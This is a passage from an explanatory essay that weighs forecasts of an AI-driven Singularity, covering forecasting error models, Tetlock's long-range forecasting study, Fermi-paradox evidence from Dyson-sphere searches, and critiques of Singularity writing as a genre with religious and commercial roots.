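Four questions are a small sample, and they are closely related. Someone who misjudged how quickly language models would improve would probably get all four wrong, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones. Still, both groups erred in the same direction, and the people with the best general forecasting records did worse than the experts.

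The institute found a similar error in biology. Most of the specialists and superforecasters in another study thought AI would not match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. An AI system matched such a team on a test in 2025, before the institute had published the forecasts.

Forecasts of when AI will reach more general abilities have shifted both earlier and later. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Later that year, Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to a later date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that human-level AI was not coming in 2027 and would probably not come this decade.

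About a year later, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress a great deal. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They gave AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of outperforming top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

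Their main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. This is relevant because their forecast depends on that feedback. But it is a single estimate with wide uncertainty, and a forecast that can shift by years because of it could shift back by as much.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote one of the main papers on how AI could produce explosive economic growth, expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, he put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. His median date for full automation is 2040.

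Part of the gap arises because the two sides are predicting different things. Automating AI research is a much smaller task than automating all work. Their forecasts of AI that outperforms human experts are easier to compare, but they still differ substantially. The AI Futures Project's contributors put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at one third or more, while Erdil puts it at one fifth by the end of 2028.

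## Why predictions over centuries are hard to test

We will soon know whether the forecasts for 2027 to 2029 were right. Kurzweil's dates for filling the solar system and then the universe are one to three centuries away, so judging them now requires indirect evidence. Some of it comes from the record of shorter forecasts. The rest comes from astronomical observation, because any older civilizations elsewhere would have had plenty of time to do what Kurzweil expects of ours.

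### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, to estimate how reliable forecasts based on past trends are. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so errors tend to grow with the length of the forecast. The forecaster must also estimate the constant from a limited record, and any mistake in that estimate adds to the error with every year of the forecast.

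With m years of data, a forecast for τ years ahead has a squared error of about

K²(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the volatility, the typical size of the yearly shocks in natural logarithms. The accumulated shocks contribute τ, and the misjudged trend contributes τ²/m.

In Kurzweil's 2002 calculation, computing grows by 90 powers of ten in 300 years. Suppose the forecaster has 60 years of data and K is 0.5. The bracket is then 300 + 1,500 = 1,800, and its square root is about 42. Multiplying by 0.5 gives an error of 21 in natural logarithms, or about nine powers of ten in either direction. Actual growth should fall within that range about two times in three.

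The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24 for transistors, 0.38 for memory chips and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, which would give errors of about 4, 7 and 15 powers of ten. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, but in their model this raises the error by at most about 40 per cent.

Computing power growing a thousandfold a decade takes only thirty years to increase by nine powers of ten. If the model held for three centuries, Kurzweil's date would be roughly right.

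The greater danger is that the trend itself changes. Suppose computing grows a thousandfold per decade for the first fifty years of a 300-year forecast, then about 32-fold per decade for the rest. The total would fall 37 powers of ten short of the forecast, about four times the typical error. Under the model, the chance of a shortfall that large is well under one in a thousand, because the average growth rate is assumed never to change.

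Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only earlier data. None looked more than twenty years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the model predicted. Some of the trends changed during those years, so the test covers ordinary changes of pace, but it provides little evidence about what happens over 300 years. Farmer and Lafond also mention that computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods, which suggests that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for about fifty years at a time.

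They also left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, but a forecaster can identify such technologies only after seeing the results. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into use in the 1950s. The price of solar cells has since fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive.

Another forecasting method, Wright's law, predicts a technology's cost from the number of units made so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that when one was badly wrong, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. A projection supported by both methods is therefore not much more reassuring than a projection supported by one.

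### Curves that look alike

Even an accurate record of a quantity's past growth may not show which kind of curve the quantity follows. For example, three quantities could all be growing by 1 per cent a year today but follow different curves. One follows an S-curve and has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, another grows exponentially, and the third follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 100 years. The table shows how many times larger each becomes.

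| Years from now | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 300 | 17 | 20 | Infinite since year 100 |
| 600 | 81 | 403 | Infinite since year 100 |

After ten years the three curves differ by about half a per cent, which ordinary noise in the data would hide. The S-curve and the exponential remain hard to tell apart for centuries, which is why the argument over whether computing follows an S-curve has lasted so long.

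Li and colleagues used their model of randomly timed improvements to calculate how soon an observer could tell an intelligence explosion from steady growth. Their observer has big advantages, because it sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and exactly how much an explosion would speed up improvement. It makes a single decision, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error whichever answer is true. The figures below are for an explosion that takes between 17 and 25 months on average.

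| Size of each improvement | Improvements the observer must see | Months until then | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can recognise an explosion with more than half the time left if progress consists of many small steps, but with only about eight days left if it consists of a few huge ones. An observer who doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be can't rely on any fixed number of improvements to tell an explosion from steady growth, because a weak enough acceleration always looks steady.

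When each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the typical error in predicting the date is always 37 per cent of the time left.

Real observers are worse off because they cannot simply count improvements. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI system, many of them on related results, and three were removed the next day because of a sign error. It is unclear how many new ideas the release contained.

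Time would still provide a test of the runaway claim. Li and colleagues took one published range for r, the returns to research effort, and turned it into a probability distribution. It gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1, so that fully automated research would accelerate. If it did, growth would reach infinity within about 17 months in half of the cases, but would take more than ten years in 7 per cent of them. So if AI took over all AI research and ten years went by without an explosion, the 74 per cent should fall to about 18. That would be strong evidence against the runaway claim, though not a refutation. (The average wait in this model is infinite, because r can be so close to 1 that the explosion takes almost forever.)

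### How seldom anyone checks long forecasts

The best evidence on whether people can forecast decades ahead would be a large set of old forecasts with known results. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for one in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found very little he could learn from. He also commissioned a new study of old forecasts, which had many of the same problems.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to test. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the city figures found for the study covered only other years. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rival method to compare their forecasts with.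 As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran even the best-known forecasting exercises never checked how accurate they were.

Kurzweil does better than most of these forecasters because he gives a figure precise enough to check: 10⁶⁰ operations per second for $1,000 in 2100. But his Epoch Six, in which the universe wakes up, can't be checked because nobody has said how an observer would tell that this had happened.

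In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three co-authors scored forecasts that he had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether countries' borders would change.

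The study used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table also includes an imaginary forecaster who knows in advance how often such events will happen and always gives that percentage.

| Topic | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
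|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons | Always gives the average | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Always gives the average | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Some people can forecast 25 years ahead on some questions. Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly beat the others, probably because building a bomb requires a visible programme and a strong motive. Specialists on borders had no such advantage, and after 25 years both groups did only slightly better than the average.

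When Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the trend in errors, forecasts about borders looking slightly more than 50 years ahead were no better than always saying 50 per cent. Specialists on nuclear weapons would still beat that standard at 100 years, but it is easy to beat when most of the events never happen. Someone who predicted in 1997 that no border would change for 25 years would also have beaten it.

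The samples were small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Predictions of the Singularity are harder because they concern rapid change and an event that has never happened.

A single outcome can't show whether the probability assigned to it was right. In 1997, specialists put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent, and the other forecasters put it at 18 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, even though their reasoning would have been the same. Both groups put the chance by 2097 at about 40 per cent, and either outcome will be compatible with that estimate.

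### Chains of conditions

Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will fill the universe before 2200 requires several things to go right. This example keeps the illustrative probabilities of 90 per cent for the near claim and 50 per cent for the runaway claim, but splits the cosmic claim into three steps. The probabilities for these steps are also invented, and each is conditional on the steps before it.

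| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Machines surpass people | 90 per cent |
| They improve themselves at a growing pace | 50 per cent |
| Civilization survives and chooses to expand | 40 per cent |
| Self-copying probes work | 50 per cent |
| Physics allows a usable way round the speed of light | 2 per cent |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.18 per cent, or about one chance in 550, although only one of the steps looks very unlikely by itself. Even small risks matter over long periods. A civilization with a 1 per cent chance of collapse every year would have a 63 per cent chance of collapsing within a century and a 95 per cent chance within three.

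Treating a prediction as a long chain of steps can also make it look less likely than it is. A critic can split any claim into more and more steps, and ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to only 35 per cent. People tend to forget that success at one step often makes the next more likely. For example, a civilization that has built superhuman machines is more likely to get self-copying probes to work.

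The worst mistake is to ignore other routes to the same result. A civilization with billions of years to spread needs neither an intelligence explosion nor a way around the speed of light. Removing those two steps from the table raises the combined probability from 0.18 per cent to 18 per cent. The numbers are invented and aren't estimates of the real chances, but the example shows that most of the doubt can come from requiring the result by a deadline.

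Writing the steps down also provides earlier tests. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years at 18 per cent. One gives the regime a 20 per cent chance of surviving and a 90 per cent chance of building a bomb if it does, while the other puts these chances at 90 and 20 per cent. Whether the regime survives can show which of them reasoned better, which the bomb alone can't do. Self-copying machines would similarly test one step in Kurzweil's chain, and people might build them long before anything leaves the solar system.

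### Appeals to what later minds will discover

Kurzweil is confident that a greater intelligence will find a way around any obstacle, if there is one. This claim can't be proved wrong by any date, because if nobody has found a shortcut through space by 2100, he can say that the intelligence of 2100 was not yet great enough, and he can say the same in 2200 or 3000. His bet that people will get past the speed of light within a couple of hundred years is better, because it will be wrong if they haven't done so by then.

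Physics could still refute a claim that can't be tested by waiting for a date to pass. For instance, a theory of quantum gravity might rule out useful wormholes. Kurzweil could answer that a later theory might allow them, but that answer would go against the best evidence of the time.

Sceptics can protect themselves in the same way. Someone who thinks machines will never really be intelligent can say that each new achievement didn't require intelligence after all. Tetlock and colleagues describe this problem in the debate over long-range forecasting, where both sides can explain away almost any result. They suggest that opponents agree on a test beforehand and state how likely each possible result is if their own view is right. If one side gives a result a 50 per cent chance and the other gives it 10 per cent, that result should multiply the odds of the first side's view against the other's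 by five.

The claim that "later minds will find a way" is very weak by this standard, because it makes no result this century more likely than any other.

### Kurzweil's argument from the silent sky

Astronomers can test the cosmic claim now by looking for signs of older civilizations. If civilizations like ours normally fill their surroundings, older ones should already have done so, and the results might be visible.

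Kurzweil accepts this reasoning in his 2005 book. He argues that a civilization needs only a few centuries to go from radio to engineering on a vast scale, which is almost no time compared with the age of the universe. If other civilizations existed, some should therefore be millions of years ahead of us and impossible to miss. Since nobody has seen any, he concludes that we are probably the first.

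The timing part of the argument is strong. If civilizations appeared at random over a billion years, the chance that a given one was within 300 years of our stage would be less than one in a million. Nearly all of them would be far ahead of us or not exist yet.

Astronomers have looked for the waste heat that such engineering should produce. A civilization that surrounds a star with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere, still has to get rid of the energy it uses. Collectors at about the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun would glow in the infrared, so the star would look unusually faint in visible light and unusually bright in infrared.

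The Ĝ survey searched about 100,000 galaxies for this effect, using data from an infrared space telescope. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that the survey found no galaxies where a civilization was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and only a few whose light was consistent with more than 50 per cent. Dusty galaxies also glow in the infrared, so those few are not good evidence of engineering.

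Dust also complicates searches for single Dyson spheres. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about five million stars in our Galaxy and found seven candidates, all small red stars that appeared to give off extra infrared light. Another team soon found radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggests that the extra light in those cases comes from dusty galaxies far behind the stars.

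The galaxy survey is a good test of Kurzweil's version of the future, in which intelligence uses nearly all the matter and energy around it. But the survey would have missed more modest projects, such as a civilization that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight. A computer almost as cold as the space around it would also be hard to find, because it would give off heat at wavelengths the survey did not cover.

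### Whether an empty sky is surprising

The physicist Enrico Fermi famously asked in 1950 where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the huge number of places where civilizations could arise and the lack of any sign of them. People often estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy with the Drake equation,

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

The Drake equation multiplies the rate at which stars form (R*) by the share of stars that have planets (f_p), the number of habitable planets in each such system (n_e), the share of those planets that develop life (f_l), the share of those that develop intelligence (f_i), the share of those that develop detectable technology (f_c), and the number of years a civilization stays detectable (L).

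Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from treating uncertain numbers as if they were known. Suppose the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one star in a billion, or 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than 1 in 10⁴³. If the nine factors vary at random over that range, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21 per cent. The average number of civilizations is the same in both cases, but in the second it comes mostly from a few very crowded galaxies.

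The real uncertainty is far larger, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary over a couple of hundred powers of ten. Before accounting for any searches for alien life, they estimated a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then calculated how different observations would change those figures.

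| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Nobody within about 60 light years | 57 per cent | 42 per cent |
| No fully engineered galaxy among 100,000 | 66 per cent | 54 per cent |
| No settlers have reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6 per cent | 85 per cent |

The last row supports Kurzweil's conclusion most strongly, but only on the assumption that civilizations spread between the stars, which is part of what he needs to show. Without that assumption, silence could mean either that there is nobody else or that there are others who cannot or do not spread.

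For the row on engineered galaxies, Sandberg and colleagues gave a 50 per cent chance that engineering a whole galaxy is possible, and assumed that, if it is, one civilization in a hundred succeeds. Working backwards from their results suggests that the survey should reduce that 50 per cent to about 30. The lack of any sign of other civilizations is therefore modest evidence against the cosmic claim, as well as evidence that we are alone.

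The empty sky is limited evidence against Kurzweil because scientists know so little about the origin of life. If life very rarely begins, that easily explains why the sky is empty, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that we can learn very little from it about whether interstellar travel is possible or whether humanity will soon die out. That conclusion would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than about seven powers of ten. If they found that life begins easily and often leads to intelligence, the empty sky would become a serious problem for Kurzweil.

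Kurzweil's hope of getting round the speed of light already makes the absence of any sign of other civilizations harder to explain. If nothing can travel faster than light, a distant civilization may not have had time to get here. But if shortcuts exist and take only a few centuries to find, a slightly older civilization in any galaxy the shortcuts could reach might already have arrived. Kurzweil would then have to assume that we are first among billions of galaxies, not just in our own neighbourhood.

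### Civilizations that are on their way or hard to see

Even if civilizations do expand, seeing no others doesn't show that we are the first. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and colleagues, calls aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Loud aliens would be hard to see before they arrived. If they set out from a billion light years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light, they would get here only about 110 million years after the first light from their expansion, ignoring the expansion of space. At 99 per cent, the gap would be about 10 million years. Most civilizations as young as ours would therefore see no aliens, even if loud aliens were already spreading through the universe.

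The paper also uses loud aliens to explain why humanity appeared so early, even though many stars will shine for trillions of years and most civilizations might be expected to arise much later. If loud aliens eventually fill the universe, new civilizations can appear only before that happens. The model has three adjustable numbers, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from existing data to within about a factor of four.

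The argument for loud aliens works only if humanity's early appearance needs explaining. The longest-lived stars are small and red, and their planets may be poorly suited to complex life. If so, our appearance at this date is much less unusual, and the argument is much weaker.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might also spread through a galaxy quietly, without making it look engineered. The paper agrees that civilizations running whole galaxies must be rare or absent, and recommends looking for alien objects nearby and for much weaker signs of technology. Quiet expansion would still not support Kurzweil's prediction, because intelligence that had saturated a galaxy's matter and energy would be hard to overlook. The idea also shares a weakness with most explanations based on alien behavior. If civilizations are common, nearly all of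 them must stay quiet, because a single loud one would be enough to change what we see in the sky.

Larger surveys will probably not change the 30 per cent estimate much if they keep finding nothing. How life begins is so uncertain that searching a thousand times as many galaxies would lower the estimate by only about one percentage point. But a single confirmed engineered galaxy would prove that such engineering is possible and that we were not the first.

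## What it means to call the Singularity a genre

Some critics treat the Singularity as a genre of futurism, a body of writing about the future with shared conventions. They do so because a prediction can attract readers, money and imitators even if nobody can check it for centuries. Detective novels, for example, have a crime, suspects and a solution. Writing about the Singularity would be a genre in the same sense if it had a shared plot, recurring elements, authority borrowed from science, and dates that can change without damaging the story.

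A text can have all these marks and still be right, because they describe how people write about the Singularity, not whether it will happen.

### Testing the texts against the marks

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil share a plot in which people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it designs better machines, and people are soon far behind. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), traces this plot to pulp magazines. In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), computers design more advanced computers. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), mathematicians use one artificial brain to calculate a more complicated one. After ten such steps, nobody can check the machines that run the world economy.

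The Singularity later became a familiar plot in fiction. Becker quotes the critic Jo Walton, who wrote that most science fiction had to call itself "post-Singularity" or explain why there hadn't been one.

One stock element of the genre is a comparison with simpler organisms. Vinge compares people with rabbits, Chalmers uses a mouse, and a character in Kurzweil's 2005 book compares us to bacteria guessing what humans will do.

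Another is the lack of an explanation for how the first thinking machine arises. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* complains that science-fiction writers keep "leaving the room" at this moment. In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), a forgotten government security program slowly grows into a mind by itself, and in *The Terminator* a military system simply "got smart". In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his essay, Vinge (1993) imagines surprised researchers protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

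Popular Science took the gap as a sign that belief in the Singularity is a kind of faith. That criticism is weaker now, because developers train large AI models and often find out only afterwards what the models can do. Vinge's joke describes their work fairly well. The article also argued that AI was producing only specialised systems and wasn't moving towards general ones, but that argument has not held up.

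The borrowed authority begins with the word "singularity" and the anecdote about von Neumann, to which even critics have added details. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), writes that von Neumann spoke of machines improving their own design, but this is not in Ulam's account. The borrowing is more serious when evidence about one subject makes claims about another more believable, as Kurzweil's charts of computer prices do for his claims about galaxies.

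The predicted dates have moved. In a 1962 essay, Good thought that a computer able to design a better one would probably exist by 1978 and cost about $500 million. Three years later he changed the date to the end of the century but kept the argument. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 his colleague Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years.

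Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, compares such forecasters with Harold Camping, an American preacher who predicted that the world would end on 21 May 2011. When it didn't, he recalculated and moved the date to October. The comparison fits the field better than it fits Kurzweil and Vinge, its two best-known authors. Kurzweil has not changed his dates, and Vinge described in advance what failure would look like. He wrote that if nobody could automate the design of better hardware, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

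An author who predicts the Singularity by a definite date can be proved wrong when that date passes, but the genre survives because the next author can reuse the plot with a new date.

### Where the cosmic ending comes from

Forecasts that end with mind filling the universe are older than the computer. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people moving into hollow globes in space, replacing most of their bodies with machinery and joining their brains into compound minds. Their descendants would turn the stars into efficient heat engines and greatly prolong the life of the universe. He suggested that humanity might eventually turn entirely into light. The main thing Kurzweil's last two epochs add to Bernal's account is computing.

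In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), civilizations surround their stars with light traps, which gave Freeman Dyson the idea for the Dyson sphere. Minds across the universe later join into one. But this cosmic mind wakes when the stars are already failing, and the creator it glimpses regards the universe as one work among many. Kurzweil also describes a universe that wakes up, but his gains control of its fate.

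Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist, gave the ending an openly religious form. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, after his death, evolution passes from matter to life and then to thought. Thinking beings form a layer around the Earth that grows more unified until it reaches the Omega Point, which Teilhard identified with God. Tipler took the name for his own theory. Teilhard's stages resemble Kurzweil's epochs, but Teilhard believed that the Omega Point already existed and was drawing evolution towards it, whereas in Kurzweil's account nothing like God exists until technology produces it.

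Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956) is the closest match to Kurzweil's faith in later minds. Two technicians ask a giant computer whether anyone can reverse the running down of the universe, and it answers that it has too little data. Over trillions of years, people ask its successors the same question and get the same answer. The last computer, which has absorbed every human mind, keeps thinking after the stars have died. It finally finds the solution and says, "Let there be light!"

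Similar endings don't prove that one author influenced another, but Vinge's 1993 essay lists *Star Maker* and several science-fiction stories among its sources. He also alternated between fiction and argument when writing about the Singularity. After *True Names*, he wrote a short opinion piece on it for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people wake in the far future to find that civilization has vanished, possibly into a Singularity. In the afterword, he tells readers that he is serious about the idea and that they will live through it. He presented the 1993 essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

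### The religious reading

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will live there in purified bodies. In the AI books, the alienation comes from having a biological body, and the new world is virtual. People enter it by copying their minds into machines, which makes them immortal.

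Kurzweil's 2005 book fits this pattern closely. He calls his body temporary, says that obsolete genetic programs govern it, and expects people to be able to change their bodies at will. The pattern fits other texts less well. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any of the three features, and Vinge feared that people might not survive to enjoy the new world. Geraci's evidence comes from books for the general public, so it is much better evidence of how some authors present AI to their readers than of how researchers work.

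Other writers have noticed the same resemblance. Broderick (2012) suggests that the Singularity may be a "secular mix" of the Apocalypse and the Second Coming. CTNS, a centre for the study of theology and science, quotes the theologian William Grassie, who calls the movement "science fiction as social movement".

Kurzweil denies that he was looking for a substitute faith. He says in the 2005 book that he began studying trends to time his inventions and product launches. But soon afterwards he includes an imagined dialogue in which Bill Gates tells him that his optimism is almost a religious faith. Kurzweil answers that "we need a new religion", one that would keep traditional religion's respect for consciousness and add the importance of knowledge. He replies "Not yet, but there will be" when Gates asks whether this religion has a God.

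The dialogue is partly a joke, since the speakers go on to consider a charismatic operating system as the religion's leader. It also doesn't contradict Kurzweil's denial, because someone can start with market research and end up with ideas that fill much of the role of a religion. He admits that the trends led him to questions about death and the purpose of life.

According to Becker, Kurzweil also traces his interest in future technology to the death of his father in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. He keeps fifty boxes of his father's belongings and expects an AI to use them to recreate his father. Becker concludes that the point of the whole enterprise is a universe where nobody's father dies.

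The standard reply is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, and a year later he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, which was later used in working atomic bombs. Chalmers wrote that the argument for a singularity "is one that we should take seriously", and he tested its premises rather than judging it by its origin.

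This reply is right about arguments that readers can check for themselves. It is weaker where the main evidence is the author's confidence, as with Kurzweil's bet that people will get around the speed of light. Wanting a result badly is a reason for others to give less weight to your hunch that it will happen.

### When "if" turns into "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticized such predictions for moving from a possibility to a demand. His *If and Then* is about the ethics of nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. *Against nanoethics* illustrates his point with a writer who says that *if* machines can build things molecule by molecule, *then* society must prepare for an age of abundance. Although nobody has checked whether machines can do this, the writer then treats the preparation as urgent, and readers come away thinking that the age of abundance is on its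 way.

Nordmann criticises the opponents of such visions as much as the supporters, because both make an incredible future seem credible before they judge it. Becker is open to this criticism himself. He argues at length that turning the universe into a computer cannot be done, and he also condemns it as morally abhorrent because it would destroy nature. (Kurzweil answers that using a ten-thousandth of the universe's matter and energy would still give 10⁸⁶ operations per second and leave the rest alone.)

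The main texts slide from "if" to "when". Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". His reason is that countries and companies compete, but treaties have sometimes restrained competitors. Becker points out that Kurzweil writes "we will" where "we may" or "we could choose to" would be more accurate. In Becker's view, Moore's law was a decision by the executives who planned and paid for it, and people who describe technology as unstoppable excuse themselves from responsibility for it.

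Kurzweil's claim about engineering the universe depends on an unchecked "if" of the kind Nordmann describes. He expects swarms of molecular machines to copy themselves from the raw material of other planets, an idea he took from the engineer Eric Drexler. In 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, told Drexler that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as the builder wants. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for molecular machines, told Becker that shrunken versions of everyday gears and levers are irrelevant at the molecular scale.

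Kurzweil thought Drexler had won the debate, because Smalley was inferring that such machines were impossible from the fact that none existed. Kurzweil has a point, since living cells already copy themselves from simple materials, but cells don't build computers or spacecraft. He also expected nanotechnology to be making almost any physical product in the 2020s, and no existing device can do that.

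A good general reply to Nordmann is that preparing for an unlikely outcome can be sensible if the outcome would be bad enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths, which would justify considerable effort to prevent them. This reasoning supports work on controlling AI, where people can take precautions now.

It works badly for Epoch Six. Some philosophers argue that the far future could contain so many lives that even a tiny chance of improving it outweighs present needs. Their conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of that chance, which nobody knows how to estimate.

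### How far the pattern reaches into research

Popular books are easy to criticize, but academic papers might be more careful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tried to find out in *AI going rogue?*, a review of papers on AI as a threat to human existence. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work and found 233 records. Removing duplicates left 188, and they kept 110 after reading the abstracts. They then read these in full and dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81 papers and recorded how it dealt with a fixed set of questions.

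Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in the papers they reviewed. Many papers treated AI as a rival to people, and a considerable share defined dangerous AI by properties such as consciousness without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Papers often included calculated probabilities, and one put the chance of AI with general human abilities within a few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses look objective. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. One exception was Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis.

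The review is useful evidence that peer review does not remove the genre's habits, but it has weaknesses. Bareis and colleagues write "many" or "a small number" without giving counts, so readers cannot tell whether a fault appears in twenty papers or sixty. Their search terms also selected papers about catastrophe. A study of chip supply that never mentioned extinction or loss of control would probably not have been found, which may partly explain why the sampled papers say so little about chips. They acknowledge that critics of the idea seem to publish outside the databases they searched. They also ran the search two years before METR measured faster AI progress inside a company.

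The artist and researcher Dejan Grba suggests a quicker test of whether a claim has any content. Grba (2025) says in *Insidious Imaginaries* that readers can usually replace "superintelligence" or "singularity" with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning. The substitution works well on Kurzweil's claim that a vast intelligence will find a way past any obstacle. It fails on the growth models of Chan and colleagues because their automated researchers can run short of computing power, a limit that a miracle would not have.

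Grba's wider attack is less careful, because calling AI speculation "utterly frivolous" ignores the difference between a claim about galaxies and a claim that researchers can test by measurement. He is more convincing about the influence of science fiction, which has inspired several generations of engineers and which some universities use to teach AI. An idea that everyone in a field grew up with can seem more probable than the evidence justifies.

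### Who gains from the story

Companies that build AI have an interest in claims that the Singularity is near and that machine intelligence will run away. O'Sullivan argues that ordinary business measures seem irrelevant if a company is building humanity's last invention, which helps explain why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI before it had a steady path to profit. He also thinks predictions of human-level AI in five to twenty years are convenient because the date is close enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to be held accountable yet.

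Warnings can be useful to companies too. Grba notes that leading AI companies often describe advanced AI as dangerous and then argue that only developers with strong internal controls should be allowed to build it. Such a rule would keep out smaller competitors. O'Sullivan adds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

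Kurzweil's ideas have also had corporate support. He co-founded Singularity University in 2008 with money from Google and other technology firms, and Google's co-founder Larry Page invited him to join Google in 2012. Davis goes further than the other critics and argues that the desire for immortality guides the whole corporate pursuit of general AI. That seems too strong, since selling software to businesses is a sufficient motive.

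Commercial interest is a reason to distrust a company's claims, but it doesn't make them false, and it can't explain why scientists outside the companies now give similar warnings. Bareis and colleagues themselves note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among those making the strongest claims. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks, and Bengio is a university professor. Their paper with Chan also has authors from AI companies, so it is not fully independent, but its argument does not depend on trusting the companies.

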